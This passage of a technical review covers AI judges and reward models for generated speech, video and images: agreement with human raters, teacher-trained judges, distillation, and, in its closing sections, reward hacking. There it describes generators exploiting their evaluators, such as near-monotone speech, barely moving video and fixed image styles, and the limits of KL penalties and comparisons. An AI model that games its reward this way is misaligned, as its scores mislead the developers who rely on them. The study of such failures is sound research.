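Untrained judges, like the trained one in REAL, can rank whole systems well despite many errors on single pairs. Manakul and colleagues showed this with 7,800 pairs of chatbot answers converted from text to speech. GPT-4o-Audio matched the human verdict (first, second or tie) only 55.6% of the time, yet its ranking of the chatbots correlated at 0.97 with the human ranking. The human labels came from people who had read the answers, so this tested how well the model judged content, not voices.

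A second test, SpeakBench, also covered delivery. Thirteen systems responded to 82 spoken requests, such as telling a bedtime story in a whisper. The best set-up gave Gemini-2.5-Flash separate prompts about the words, the delivery and the sound quality, then took a majority vote. Its ranking of the systems correlated with people's at 0.91, compared with 0.85 for a single prompt.

The systems differed widely, however, with human win rates from 12% to 80%. The judge was less reliable in the middle of the table. One system, which combined a speech recogniser, the language model Llama 3 and a speech generator, was ranked third by the judge but seventh by people. A developer choosing between two versions of one generator is making a comparison more like those between mid-table systems. Averaging also can't remove an error that always favours the same system, such as a bias towards louder speech.

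### Judging video with sound

In *Omni-Judge*, Liang, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested the open model Qwen3-Omni on video with sound. For each of 300 prompts written by real users, they generated one clip with OpenAI's Sora 2 and one with Google's Veo 3. Six PhD students rated the clips from 1 to 5 on nine qualities. Qwen3-Omni rated the same qualities, with a separate instruction for each and only the inputs needed to judge it. For synchronisation, for instance, the model received the sound and picture but not the prompt.

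The table gives rank correlations with the human ratings for six of the qualities. "Older measure" is the best specialised measure the team tried for that quality.

| Quality | Sora 2: Qwen3-Omni | Sora 2: older measure | Veo 3: Qwen3-Omni | Veo 3: older measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound matches prompt | 0.35 | 0.17 | 0.26 | 0.29 |
| Picture matches prompt | 0.15 | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| Sound, picture and prompt agree | 0.15 | 0.09 | 0.22 | 0.28 |
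| Sound matches picture | 0.12 | 0.21 | 0.16 | 0.32 |
| Synchronisation | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.05 | 0.29 |
| Video quality | 0.02 | 0.08 | −0.04 | 0.09 |

Liang and colleagues conclude that Qwen3-Omni is strong on meaning and weak on video quality and synchronisation. The weaknesses are clear, but the model is strong only relative to the older measures. It beat them on all three questions about the prompt for Sora 2 but on none for Veo 3, and even its best correlation is modest. Prediction was difficult partly because people rated most clips highly. Video quality averaged 4.3 for Sora 2 and 4.5 for Veo 3, which left little variation for any measure to predict.

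The judge also rated timing too highly. It gave Sora 2 an average of 4.4 for synchronisation, while people gave it 3.4 and complained of speech without lip movement.

### Why perception is the weak point

Like VideoReward, a general-purpose judge typically receives only a few frames from each second of video, and an encoder converts each frame into a limited number of tokens. At two frames per second, a flicker that lasts a tenth of a second has an 80% chance of falling between frames. At that rate, the model also can't determine exactly when lips closed or a ball hit the floor, so it has little basis for judging whether the sound came slightly late.

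Sampling more frames didn't steadily improve Qwen3-Omni's judgments. Liang and colleagues suggest that the model can't make full use of the extra frames because it learned from video at low frame rates. This fits the small average gain from extra frames that Li and colleagues found in their tests of rearranged clips.

An audio encoder compresses the whole waveform into a shorter sequence, but models seem to have learned to extract mainly the words from it. When Manakul and colleagues added noise almost as loud as the speech, GPT-4o-Audio kept most of its verdicts about the content of spoken answers. That is useful in an assistant, but a model that is good at ignoring how a recording sounds may be poorly prepared to judge that sound. *GSRM* tested text-only language models on measurements of the voice instead of the recording, and concluded that the main obstacle was extracting fine vocal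 cues from raw audio rather than reasoning about them.

Longer reasoning can't supply information that never reaches the model. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models in November 2026 on 544 questions that most people can answer easily. A language model attributed 73% of the wrong answers to visual perception, usually because the tested model had misjudged a position or direction or miscounted objects. A second language model put the share at 72%. Moving Gemini 4 Carbon from low to high reasoning effort raised its score for consistently correct answers by 42 points on mathematical and symbolic tasks, but by only 3 points on vision.

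These failures are now uncommon in the best models, which answered 96% to 98% of all the questions correctly on a single try. But the visual questions used still images and had definite answers. Noticing a brief stutter in a video is harder, and whether it bothers viewers is partly a matter of taste.

### What to delegate without training

Models that haven't been trained as judges are most dependable when they can decide from the words alone. *Why Full-Duplex Speech Models Collapse in Long Conversations* (2026) covers systems that listen and talk at the same time and sometimes start producing gibberish. Gemini read transcripts of 40 one-minute clips and agreed with the majority of eight listeners on 36 of them. It missed 4 of the 24 clips that the listeners called gibberish and never flagged normal speech. A developer could reasonably use such a judge to discard broken clips before anyone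 listens to them.

General-purpose models also seem suitable for a first screening of whether a requested sound, such as a laugh, is present. Gemini 3 Pro agreed with Fish Audio's raters on 76.2% of these judgments, which is too low for a final decision. Untrained judges may also be useful in languages that specialised evaluators don't cover. On Thai speech, GPT-4o-Audio with joined examples reached 64.0%, slightly above the three specialised models that Manakul and colleagues tested, although those models did better on most of the English and Mandarin comparisons.

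For properties with a clear definition, a simple program is often better than a judge. Manakul and colleagues calculated the correct answers for their speaking-rate task by dividing the number of speech sounds by the length of the clip. A developer who has the script can do the same calculation. GPT-4o-Audio got only 55.3% of the answers right with four joined examples. For synchronisation, a specialised measure such as Synchformer is a more sensible starting point, since it did better than Qwen3-Omni on both video generators.

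No such formula exists for choosing the more natural of two good readings, or the video with more convincing movement. Untrained judges also perform worst on these close pairs, so a developer who needs such choices for training still has to ask people or train a judge.

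## Training a judge with a language model as its teacher

Developers need only human preferences to train a scalar reward model. Training a generative reward model also requires examples of written reasons. Paying people to write tens of thousands of them would be expensive, but a teacher model can write them instead.

### Imitation, then reinforcement learning

Zhang and colleagues trained a generative reward model, SpeechJudge-GRM, on 42,000 of their preference pairs. They started from Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, which agreed with listeners on 60.6% of test pairs before training. The training had three steps:

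1. The teacher, Gemini-2.5-Flash, wrote an analysis of the two clips in each pair and then scored them.
2. Gemini preferred the same clip as the listeners in 25,000 pairs. The team trained Qwen to reproduce what Gemini had written about these pairs.
3. The other 17,000 pairs went to reinforcement learning with a variant of GRPO. The judge wrote eight analyses of each pair, and an analysis earned 1 if its verdict matched the human label and −1 if it didn't.

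If six of the eight analyses reach the right verdict, the average reward is 0.5. Training then makes each correct analysis somewhat more probable and lowers the probability of each wrong one three times as strongly. The reasons don't affect the reward, so the judge can develop its own. Zhang and colleagues started with imitation rather than reinforcement learning because they considered untrained Qwen too weak at following instructions.

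The human labels therefore keep Gemini's wrong verdicts out of the imitation stage and supply the reward afterwards. But some of the 17,000 "hard" pairs may have doubtful labels. Gemini agreed with people on about 60% of the training pairs, which included split votes, and on 70.5% of the test pairs, on which all the raters had agreed.

The table gives the accuracy at each stage. "Ten votes" means that the judge analysed each pair ten times and the majority verdict counted.

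| Judge | Regular speech | Expressive speech | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar model, Bradley–Terry loss | 77.5% | 69.5% | 72.7% |
| After imitation | 77.8% | 73.7% | 75.3% |
| After imitation, ten votes | 77.4% | 77.6% | 77.6% |
| After reinforcement learning | 79.0% | 76.0% | 77.2% |
| After reinforcement learning, ten votes | 80.5% | 78.7% | 79.4% |

The final judge scored almost seven points higher than its teacher. Most of its lead over the scalar model came from expressive speech, where judging depends on whether an unusual delivery suits the text. Reinforcement learning added only 1.9 points, which could be chance with 1,000 test pairs. Ten votes after imitation did about as well as one vote after reinforcement learning, so a developer can get the extra accuracy by using more compute either during training or every time the judge runs.

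Reinforcement learning may matter more on unfamiliar material. In the 500 pairs of a human recording and a commercial clone of the same voice, the judge chose the human recording 40.8% of the time after imitation and 62.4% after reinforcement learning. The scalar model chose it 50.4% of the time. Zhang and colleagues suspect that imitation made the judge memorise patterns in Gemini's text. Nobody checked whether listeners preferred the human recordings, so the 22-point increase is easier to interpret than either figure alone.

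Written reasons don't always improve accuracy. When Cao and colleagues ran a similar comparison, their scalar model beat the generative one. They used an older base model and derived their preferences from average scores, and either could explain the different result.

### Where the reasons come from

A teacher that listens to the clips can only write about what it detects in them, and general-purpose models miss a lot in a voice. Meta's *GSRM* instead measures the voice before asking the teacher for reasons. A program finds every vowel in the recording and measures its length, its loudness, its average pitch, how much the loudness and pitch vary, and whether the pitch rises or falls. It then converts most of these numbers into words such as "low" or "very high".

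The teacher, GPT-4o, receives the transcript and measurements for each sentence, but not the recording. It notes the likely context, any filler words, the strengths and the possible problems. It then receives the ratings that people gave and writes an explanation leading to them. Meta trained Qwen2.5-Omni-7B on 4,579 recordings paired with these texts. The trained judge receives only the audio and writes the analysis itself.

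Without the sentence-by-sentence notes, the judge's correlation with human ratings on an unfamiliar speech system fell by about 0.08, and without the pitch measurements it fell by more than 0.12.

However, a teacher that already knows the answer can justify almost any score. In one of Meta's examples, the judge describes the delivery as generally dynamic and natural and rates five qualities between 3 and 5 out of 5. It then gives an overall score of 2, which matches the score people gave but hardly follows from the judge's reasons.

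Comparing the verdict with a human label doesn't solve this problem either. Song and colleagues point out that an analysis can pick the right clip while describing something that isn't in the audio. For REAL, they used several models to check each other's observations. Two speech models, Qwen3.5-Omni and Step-Audio-R1.1, first analyse both clips independently. A third model works out when each character of the text is spoken. A language model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, then looks for disagreements and has the speech models re-examine particular moments, such as a pause that only one of them reported. It can make up to 15 calls per pair before writing the final report.

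Song and colleagues discarded the reports whose verdict differed from the human label, which left 11,947 for training a single judge. They also inserted a time marker into the judge's audio input every two seconds so it could refer to specific moments. Removing the markers lowered accuracy by about 1.5 points.

Discussion among the models improved the verdicts only slightly. The group was right on 80.9% of 400 fairly easy pairs, compared with 79.8% for Qwen3.5-Omni alone. The discussion may have made the descriptions more accurate, but Song and colleagues didn't measure that.

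Zhang and colleagues used another language model to check their judge's reasons against the final scores, and it classed them as consistent in 98% of cases. Speech researchers then rated how well the reasons fitted the audio, on a scale of 1 (mostly invented), 2 (right about the general tendency, but with coarse or partly wrong details) and 3 (correct and specific). The judge averaged 2.17 and Gemini 2.00. Developers can use such explanations to decide where to listen, but the details aren't reliable enough to diagnose a fault.

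### Rewarding the reasons as well as the verdict

The reward used to train a judge needs as much care as the reward used to train a generator. In *GSRM*, Meta tried training the judge by imitation on 500 recordings and then by reinforcement learning on the other 4,079. In one version, the judge's reward fell in proportion to the distance between its score and the human score. This judge gave nearly every clip the same score, because a middling score is never far from the human one, and the correlation between its scores and human scores fell to 0.01.

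A second reward was close to 1 for an accurate score and fell quickly as the error grew. It avoided the collapse but raised the correlation only from 0.25 to 0.27. Imitation on all 4,579 recordings reached a correlation of 0.47. Together with the small gain in SpeechJudge-GRM, these results suggest that a judge gets most of its ability from the written examples, and that reinforcement learning works best as a final step.

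Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *UniSRM*, rewarded the reasons too. Their judge scores both clips on several qualities before choosing one. For two readings of the same sentence, these are accuracy of the text, similarity to the reference voice, expressiveness and naturalness. The judge earns one point for the right verdict and up to one more for the share of qualities on which it prefers the same clip as the reference scores. If it gets three of the four comparisons right, it earns 0.75 for them. (It also loses a point for breaking the answer format.)

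They applied this to ordinary speech pairs, to pairs in which one clip fits a described scene better, and to replies in a conversation.

| Training | Speech pairs | Scene, English | Scene, Chinese | Conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 60.2% | 67.2% | 71.0% | 74.6% |
| Plus reward for the verdict | 60.4% | 80.8% | 81.4% | 82.5% |
| Plus reward for verdict and reasons | 65.1% | 85.6% | 91.3% | 88.9% |

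Rewarding the judge only for its verdict made some of its reasons less accurate. On ordinary speech pairs, its accuracy in judging which clip followed the text better fell from 83.5% to 76.9%, and rewarding the reasons brought it back to 83.3%. This matters to developers who want to use the separate scores to train a generator.

However, the reference scores for these pairs came from Gemini, so the second reward partly trains the judge to agree with Gemini. The high scores on conversations are also less impressive given that choosing the clip with fewer recognition errors was right 84.1% of the time, probably because many of the worse replies contained the wrong words.

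### What happened when these judges trained generators

Zhang and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether a judge can replace listeners in training, which included their comparison of offline and online DPO. They trained a small text-to-speech model that had not been used to collect the preferences. They trained it in four ways, and speech researchers compared each resulting model with the original on 70 samples.

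| Source of the preferences | Gain in naturalness (CMOS) | Clips with correct text |
|---|---|---|
| INTP, an existing dataset about intelligibility | 0.18 ± 0.07 | 87% |
| Human labels from SpeechJudge | 0.16 ± 0.08 | 91% |
| Judge's labels on the INTP clips | 0.21 ± 0.12 | 91% |
| Judge's labels on new clips made during training | 0.25 ± 0.09 | 90% |

The original model read the text correctly 84% of the time, so all four methods improved both qualities. The judge's labels did at least as well as the human ones, but the margins of error overlap so much that the result only supports calling them roughly equal. A difference of a few hundredths of a point in either direction could easily have gone unnoticed.

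The comparison also changed the clips along with the source of the labels. People labelled clips from the six SpeechJudge generators, while the judge labelled clips from INTP, which may have been better or worse training material. It would have been cleaner to have the judge relabel the SpeechJudge pairs. The two INTP runs used the same clips, and training on the judge's labels gained 0.03 points more than training on the original ones, which is well within the margin of error.

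The feedback still came indirectly from people, because the judge had learned from 42,000 human preferences. The experiment suggests that a developer can collect preferences once and then use a judge to predict preferences for new clips. This could save a lot of money, since each additional pair labelled by hand costs about as much as a pair in the first batch.

*GSRM* reports a larger improvement. Meta trained a conversational speech model with GRPO on 9,200 spoken prompts, using the average of the judge's scores for the voice and one score for the wording. Five people then compared the old and new models' answers to each of 50 prompts. The new model won on naturalness for 82% of the prompts and lost for 12%. With so few prompts, the true win rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 70% to 90%, but the improvement is clearly big. Meta didn't train the same model with a simpler reward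 model, so we can't tell how much the written reasons contributed.

This happened even though the judge was less accurate than Meta's comparison with people implies. Its scores correlated at 0.40 with average human ratings on familiar speech and at 0.47 on the unfamiliar system. Meta measured agreement between people by splitting each clip's raters into two groups and correlating the groups' averages, which gave 0.53 for both kinds of speech. Meta calls this an upper bound for any judge and concludes that GSRM comes close to it.

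The real upper bound is higher, because Meta compared the judge with the average of all the raters, which contains less random variation than the averages of the two small half-groups. The standard formula for doubling the number of raters gives the full average a reliability of 2 × 0.53 / (1 + 0.53), or about 0.69. A judge that perfectly predicted the average rating of a very large group of listeners should therefore have a correlation of about 0.83 with Meta's average, the square root of 0.69. GSRM is still well below that.

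GSRM did generalise better than the alternatives. A conventional quality predictor trained on the same ratings reached 0.38 on familiar speech, almost as good as GSRM, but only 0.24 on the unfamiliar system. As with Google's music generator, a judge can be wrong about many individual clips and still improve a generator.

### Judges fall behind newer generators

Song and colleagues tested several judges on two sets of Chinese speech. The easier set has 400 pairs from SpeechJudge, made by the same six generators as the training data. The harder set has 207 pairs from four newer and stronger generators, and at least seven of ten annotators preferred the same clip in each pair.

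| Judge | Older generators | Newer generators |
|---|---|---|
| SpeechJudge-GRM | 83.0% | 58.5% |
| UniSRM | 80.8% | 63.3% |
| REAL | 84.4% | 65.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, untrained | 79.8% | 67.3% |
| Qwen3.5-Omni, untrained | 79.8% | 67.6% |

Every judge did worse on the newer generators, as expected when the clips are closer in quality, but the trained judges also lost their lead over the untrained models. SpeechJudge-GRM went from three points ahead of them to about nine points behind. The harder set is small, so the differences of two or three points between REAL and the untrained models mean little, but SpeechJudge-GRM's drop is large enough to take seriously.

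These judges may have learned to notice faults that the newer generators rarely produce. Larger models that were not trained as judges don't have this specialisation, and they keep improving without any effort from the developer. REAL's method did raise its starting model's accuracy on the newer generators from 54.0% to 65.4%. A developer choosing a judge in late 2026 should still test a current general-purpose model before assuming that a specialised one from 2025 is better.

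### Removing the human labels

All the speech judges above depend on human labels somewhere. A developer could instead let a language model decide which clip is better, with nobody checking its choices.

The biggest advantage would be fresh labels. A labelling campaign can take months, during which a generator can change a great deal. A language model could label clips from the latest version after every round of training, which would help keep the judge up to date. It could also rate rhythm, emphasis, breathing and many other qualities separately, whereas each extra question to a human annotator takes more paid time. Its written reasons could help a developer see which faults had become rarer and which were new. Labelling would probably also be much cheaper, although a system like REAL's, with up to 15 model calls per pair, would reduce the savings.

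*Boosting Text-to-Video Generative Model with MLLMs Feedback* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) was an early attempt at this for video. The team used OpenAI's GPT-4V to build VideoPrefer, a set of 135,000 preferences covering 54,000 videos. GPT-4V rated each video from 1 to 5 for quality and for match to the prompt. The team chose GPT-4V because it agreed with people on 69.7% of pairs in an existing dataset, more than the other models they tried.

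Wu, Huang and colleagues then trained the same kind of reward model on different labels and tested it on three sets of human preferences. Its average accuracy was 66.4% with GPT-4V's labels, 65.8% with human labels and 67.5% with both. These scores are weaker evidence that machine labels can replace human ones than they first appear, because the two training sets contained different videos. Much of the reward model's accuracy also came from earlier human choices. It started from a model that had been trained on people's choices between images and scored 59.3% without further training. The researchers kept most of that model fixed and trained mainly the part that follows changes over time.

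The evidence from speech is less encouraging. In the imitation stage, Wang and colleagues trained their judge on 11,146 ordinary speech pairs with unchecked labels from Gemini-2.0-Flash. Its accuracy rose from 51.2% to 60.2%, about the same as the untrained Gemini-2.5-Flash at 60.4%. The developers of SpeechJudge-GRM used human labels to remove the teacher's wrong verdicts, and their judge was already about five points ahead of its teacher after imitation.

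The speech test should have favoured Wang and colleagues' judge. Three people checked each test pair, and the team kept only the pairs on which the majority agreed with Gemini-2.0-Flash, the judge's teacher. They selected the pairs for reinforcement learning in the same way. This selection makes the labels more reliable, but it also removes the cases where people could have corrected the teacher.

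Machine labels seem more promising for the words of a spoken answer. Meta trained a judge to assess whether the answers in a conversation sounded spontaneous, simple and appropriate. An open language model, GPT-OSS-120B, labelled 11,000 transcripts, judging each quality ten times and taking the majority judgment as the label. The team chose this model from several because its labels best matched the team's own reference set. On conversations from a different system, the trained judge's scores correlated at 0.84 with GPT-OSS's labels. This suggests that the judge learned to reproduce those labels, but it doesn't show how well either model agrees with listeners.

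*Evaling Video Slop* (Bril, 2026) describes the most complete example, which checks generated videos at Character.ai, a company that makes chatbot characters. Automatic measures and language models score the videos, and the company trains a small video judge on their scores. Staff periodically spend 10 to 15 minutes annotating videos. The team uses these annotations to adjust the language models, then trains the next version of the judge on the models' new scores. People still guide the system through their annotations, but they no longer label most of the training data.

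The first version of that judge performed badly. It was trained on high-quality internet videos as good examples and damaged or poorly generated videos as bad ones. It gave 9.2 for camera work to a four-second shot in which the camera never moved, and it approved the physics of videos in which people floated in the air. Bril concluded that it had learned to recognise visual polish. For the next version, his team paired real footage with generated footage, and encoded and annotated both in the same way so that the judge couldn't simply learn to detect AI-generated footage. He reports a substantial improvement but gives no figures. The team uses the judge to find and repair bad clips, not to train a generator, so it has been under less optimisation pressure than a reward model would be.

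### What could anchor an automated judge

Without human labels, a developer needs some other way to tell whether the judge is right. There are several partial substitutes:

- **Pairs with a known answer.** Wang and colleagues paired recordings that fit a scene with ones that have the wrong words or emotion, much as Li and colleagues paired original videos with damaged ones. Such pairs are cheap and reliable, but Bril's first judge shows how easily a model can find a shortcut.
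- **Consistency checks.** Wang and colleagues discarded labels that went in a circle, where clip A beat B, B beat C and C beat A. Swapping the order of the clips catches other unstable verdicts. Neither check detects a mistake that the teacher makes every time.
- **A second model.** Disagreement between models can show which pairs deserve another look. Models often share weaknesses, however, and in REAL the discussion added only about one point to the better speech model's accuracy.
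- **Programs.** These can check well-defined properties, such as the number of wrong words, but not naturalness.

None of these provides new information about what people enjoy, but a small, regular sample of human comparisons does. The few hundred pairs a developer needs to check a reward model could also help the developer choose between teachers and correct the teachers' instructions.

I expect this compromise to keep most of the benefit of automation, since a model would still label tens of thousands of pairs per round.

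### Turning a slow judge into a fast one

A judge takes longer when it has to write out its reasons. UniSRM needs about nine seconds per judgment, so comparing all 28 pairs in a group of eight clips one after another would take over four minutes. Averaging several judgments, as Meta and Zhang et al. did, multiplies that time.

A developer can train a smaller model to predict the slow judge's scores directly. Jin, Cai and colleagues (2026) did this for Alibaba's image generator in *Z-Reward*. Their 27-billion-parameter teacher writes its reasons, then rates an image from 1 to 5 on four qualities. The 9-billion-parameter student gives only the score.

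The student learns from the probabilities that the teacher assigns to every possible score. Suppose the teacher gives one image a 10% chance of a 3, a 70% chance of a 4 and a 20% chance of a 5. For another image, the chances of a 3 and a 5 are swapped. Both images would most likely receive a 4, but their expected scores are 4.1 and 3.9, a small difference that is useful for training a generator.

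If *q* is the teacher's probability for a score and *p* is the student's, the loss is the sum over all scores of

*q* × log(*q*/*p*)

The loss is zero when the two sets of probabilities match and grows as they differ more. It doesn't depend on the wording of the teacher's reasons, so the student never has to write reasons of its own.

The table compares ways of training the judge. Accuracy is the share of pairs on which the judge preferred the same image as people, excluding ties.

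| Judge | Accuracy | Tokens written |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher, 27 billion parameters | 89.6% | Full written reasons |
| Small model trained on human scores | 74.6% | 1 |
| Small model trained to reason with human scores | 84.0% | About 750 |
| Small model trained to reason like the teacher | 83.1% | About 750 |
| Small model trained on the teacher's probabilities | 88.6% | 1 |

The last student lost only one point of accuracy and wrote one token instead of about 750. It also did better than the small models that wrote out their reasons, perhaps because a model of that size can't reason well enough to benefit. The distillation step needs no new human labels, so a developer could easily repeat it on a generator's latest output. However, the teacher had learned from human scores, and the student would learn any mistakes the teacher makes on the new images.

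Jin and colleagues then used the student to train the image generator, passing the student's gradient back through the generation process. In a blind comparison on 400 prompts, annotators judged the trained generator's images against the original generator's. The share they judged better exceeded the share they judged worse by 41.3 percentage points. The student was therefore good enough to use as a reward, at least for still images.

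For video, the closest example is Character.ai's small judge, which scores a 15-second clip in about three seconds. Bril found that a larger model gave better judgments but was too slow for people waiting to revise their videos. No user is waiting while a generator trains, so a developer might accept a slower judge, or use the large model for close pairs and the small one for the rest.

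## When the generator learns to exploit the evaluator

An evaluator can score millions of clips, which gives the generator millions of chances to find the evaluator's mistakes. The highest-scoring clip in a large batch is usually fairly good, but the evaluator has also overrated it. Reward hacking is the extreme case, in which the score keeps rising while the quality of the clips stays flat or falls.

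### Picking the best of 100 clips

Suppose a clip's score is its true quality plus an error, where the two are independent and each is normally distributed with a standard deviation of one unit. The scores then have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The highest of 100 scores is, on average, about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, or about 3.5 units. Quality and error vary equally, so on average each accounts for half of that lead. The top-scoring clip is therefore about 1.8 units better than average, whereas selecting by true quality would give a clip about 2.5 units better.

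The result depends on how large the errors are. Pairwise accuracy in the table is 1/2 + arcsin(*ρ*)/π, where *ρ* is the correlation between score and quality.

| Spread of errors, relative to quality | Pairwise accuracy | Gain in score | Gain in quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 85% | 2.8 | 2.2 |
| Equal | 75% | 3.5 | 1.8 |
| Double | 65% | 5.6 | 1.1 |

The trained judges in the previous section mostly fall between the last two rows. As an evaluator becomes less accurate, the clip it scores highest looks more impressive.

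With errors like these, choosing from more clips still helps a little. The best of 10,000 clips would be 2.7 units better than average when errors and quality vary equally. Choosing from more clips lowers quality only if a few errors are much larger than the rest. Suppose one clip in 1,000 has a quirk that adds 10 units to its score without improving its quality. A batch of 100 usually contains no such clip, and the average gain in quality is about 1.6 units. A batch of 10,000 contains about ten, and one of them almost certainly gets the highest score, so the average gain drops to 1.1 units.

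### Why training is worse than selection

Selecting clips doesn't change the generator, so the quirk stays rare, but training makes it more common. Once an update reinforces a clip with the quirk, the next batch contains more such clips, which later updates also reinforce.

The exact solution to the usual training objective multiplies each clip's original probability by exp(reward/*β*), where *β* is the strength of the KL penalty, then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. With *β* = 1, ten extra units of reward raise a clip's probability relative to other clips by a factor of about 22,000. If a quirk that earned those ten units appeared in 0.1% of clips before training, it would appear in about 96% afterward.

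A differentiable reward makes the evaluator's errors easier to find, because its gradient points towards anything that raises the score, including changes that no viewer would count as an improvement. Liu and colleagues warn that, for this reason, video quality can drop noticeably while VideoReward continues to give high scores, although they don't say how often this happens. Avoiding this gradient gives little protection, however. GRPO uses only the scores, and it produced the clearest failure in speech.

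### Speech that is accurate and monotone

In *No Verifiable Reward for Prosody*, Shin, Ahn and colleagues (2025) trained a Korean speech generator for call centres. They started from an open model with one billion parameters, trained it on 36,000 hours of Korean speech, and fine-tuned it on 18 hours of one woman's side of customer calls. They then applied GRPO with 1.6 million text prompts. The reward combined the share of characters that a speech recogniser got wrong with a measure of how probable the generated tokens were, and neither part measured intonation.

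The team also tried DPO with human preferences. In each of three rounds, the current generator made new clips, people labelled 200 pairs, and the generator trained only on those pairs. The team reset the KL reference to the latest version every time, so the generator could move further from its starting point with each round.

Twenty-seven people cast 596 blind votes on which of two clips had more natural pitch and flow. The test compared nine systems, including three commercial ones, on 50 sentences from real calls.

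| Generator | Character errors | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 2.9% | 1150 |
| GRPO on accuracy | 2.2% | 754 |
| GRPO on accuracy and voice similarity | 42.6% | 879 |
| DPO, round 1 | 5.8% | 1097 |
| DPO, round 2 | 3.6% | 1190 |
| DPO, round 3 | 3.3% | 1064 |

Of the nine systems, the one trained with GRPO produced the most accurate speech and received the lowest listener rating. Its pitch varied less than the original generator's, and Shin and colleagues describe the result as near-monotone. It rated 396 Elo points below the original generator, which means listeners would choose the original about 91% of the time.

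Adding voice similarity to the reward made training unstable. Many clips contained the full sentence but did not stop after it, and the error rate rose to 42.6%. Listeners still ranked this version above the accurate but monotone version.

DPO avoided the monotone delivery, but the evidence that it improved on the original generator is weak. Only the second round beat the original, by 40 points, and each system appeared in only about 130 comparisons, so the gap could easily be chance. All three rounds also made more character errors than the original. The DPO rounds appear to have started from the original generator, so the experiment doesn't test whether human preferences can fix monotone delivery after a generator has learned it. It does show that training on 600 human judgments produced a voice listeners liked much more than training on 1.6 million prompts scored with the wrong measure.

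### Video that hardly moves

A still scene tends to score well on picture quality because less motion means fewer visible mistakes. *McSc* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found a strong negative correlation between the amount of motion in a video and its visual quality scores. An evaluator that adds such scores together will tend to favour clips with little motion.

Training VideoCrafter2, an older open video generator, with an existing method, VideoDPO, raised its total score on the VBench benchmark from 80.4 to 81.9. The total rose even though the score for the amount of motion fell from 42.5 to 32.6 and the remaining movement was less smooth.

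Their remedy changes how much each preference pair counts in DPO. The weight on the chosen clip is

0.5 + *σ*(*m*)

where *m* is how much more the chosen clip moves than the rejected one, counting both objects and camera, and *σ* is the same function as in Flow-DPO. If both clips move equally, the weight is 1. If the chosen clip moves less, with *m* = −2, the weight falls to 0.62, so the generator learns less from a clip that may have won by standing still. The rejected clip's weight is 2 minus this number, or 1.38. That part is odd, because it pushes the generator harder away from the livelier clip.

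With this weighting, the motion score was 43.3 and the total was 84.0. However, Yang and colleagues labeled the pairs with their own reward model, while VideoDPO used different labels, so some of the recovered motion may come from the better labels. Correcting for object motion alone gave a motion score of 40.6, and correcting for camera motion alone gave 38.7, which suggests the weighting does have some effect.

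The method needs only a motion score for each clip, but it corrects only a bias that someone has already noticed.

### Images with a house style

Image generators exploit their evaluators in similar ways, and the effects are easier to see in a still image. According to *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* (2026), training on human-preference rewards often makes a generator fall back on the styles, colours and layouts that the reward model scores highly. Rewards that a program can check usually do more damage, such as missing or simplified backgrounds, and it can appear very early in training. The same pattern appeared in Shin and colleagues' generated speech, where the reward measured one property precisely and no others.

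*Beyond VLM-Based Rewards* (2026) describes a reward model that scores an image's compressed latent instead of its pixels. After long training against it, a generator could add objects nobody asked for or drift in style. The paper also warns that a latent-based evaluator may miss flaws visible only in the finished pixels. Video developers who score latents to save memory face the same risk.

### Limiting how far the generator can move

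A stronger KL penalty reduces hacking, but it also reduces the real improvement. In the example with the quirk, *β* = 1 improves average quality by one unit and puts the quirk in 96% of clips. Doubling *β* to 2 cuts the quirk to 13% and halves the gain in quality. At *β* = 3, the quirk appears in about 3% of clips and the gain is a third of a unit. No setting removes only the hacking, because the penalty depends on how far the generator has moved, not on whether the move improved quality.

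The penalty may do even less in practice. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested four penalty strengths, from 0.001 to 0.1, on text models, with a large language model replacing human raters. The text model exploited its judge at every strength, much as it did with no penalty.

Stopping early requires no extra training. In the same study, the text models improved for a while before they got worse, so stopping at the peak would have kept the improvement. The peak is hard to find because the training score keeps rising past it. A developer therefore needs a periodic outside check, preferably with listeners. At the price Zhang and colleagues estimated for speech labels, 200 pairs would cost about $140. A win rate based on 200 decisive votes has a margin of error of about seven percentage points either way, so the check could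 detect a serious decline but not a slight one.

### Comparisons and ties

Some developers replace absolute scores with comparisons. *Unified Personalized Reward Model for Vision Generation* (2026) describes one such method, Pref-GRPO, which uses the results of pairwise comparisons as the reward. Its developers trace much reward hacking to "illusory advantages", which arise when GRPO treats unreliable differences in score as real.

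Comparing clips with each other limits the effect of an extreme score. Suppose one clip in a group of eight scores far above the other seven, which have nearly equal scores. With ordinary GRPO, its advantage is about 2.6, and the other clips' advantages are almost identical. If each clip's reward is instead the share of the others that it beats, the top clip's advantage is about 1.5, and the other clips' advantages are spread out. But a judge that is consistently biased toward a quirk will still choose the clip that has it. Liu, Yu and colleagues also tested pairwise judges, and a text model trained against one that gave only a verdict still showed severe reward hacking.

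Liu, Yu and colleagues found that training took about six times as long this way. Wu and colleagues found a faster compromise for images, comparing each new image with a good reference image made beforehand. With their eight-billion-parameter reward model, this raised human-checked prompt match from 71.6 to 73.0 on the generator FLUX.1-dev and from 81.0 to 81.6 on Seedream 3.0. These gains in quality don't show whether the reference made hacking less likely.

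Training the reward model on ties takes little extra work if the annotations already include them. Lian and colleagues found that their tie-aware loss gave the top clips in each group smaller advantages, which is consistent with the generator's better automatic scores. However, they didn't have people rate the trained generator. VideoReward also uses a tie-aware loss, and it still has the problem its developers warn about. Including ties seems worthwhile, but it doesn't replace human evaluation.

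### Larger reward models

Wu and colleagues make the boldest claim for a remedy. They trained reward models with between 1 billion and 26 billion parameters for ByteDance's generators and concluded that large ones resist hacking. The quality gains are substantial:

| Reward model | Accuracy on unfamiliar image pairs | Prompt match, images | Net preference, text-to-video |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 74.1 | – |
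| 1 billion parameters | 69.1% | 74.9 | +28% |
| 8 billion | 71.9% | 81.6 | +45% |
| 26 billion | 80.9% | 84.8 | +49% |

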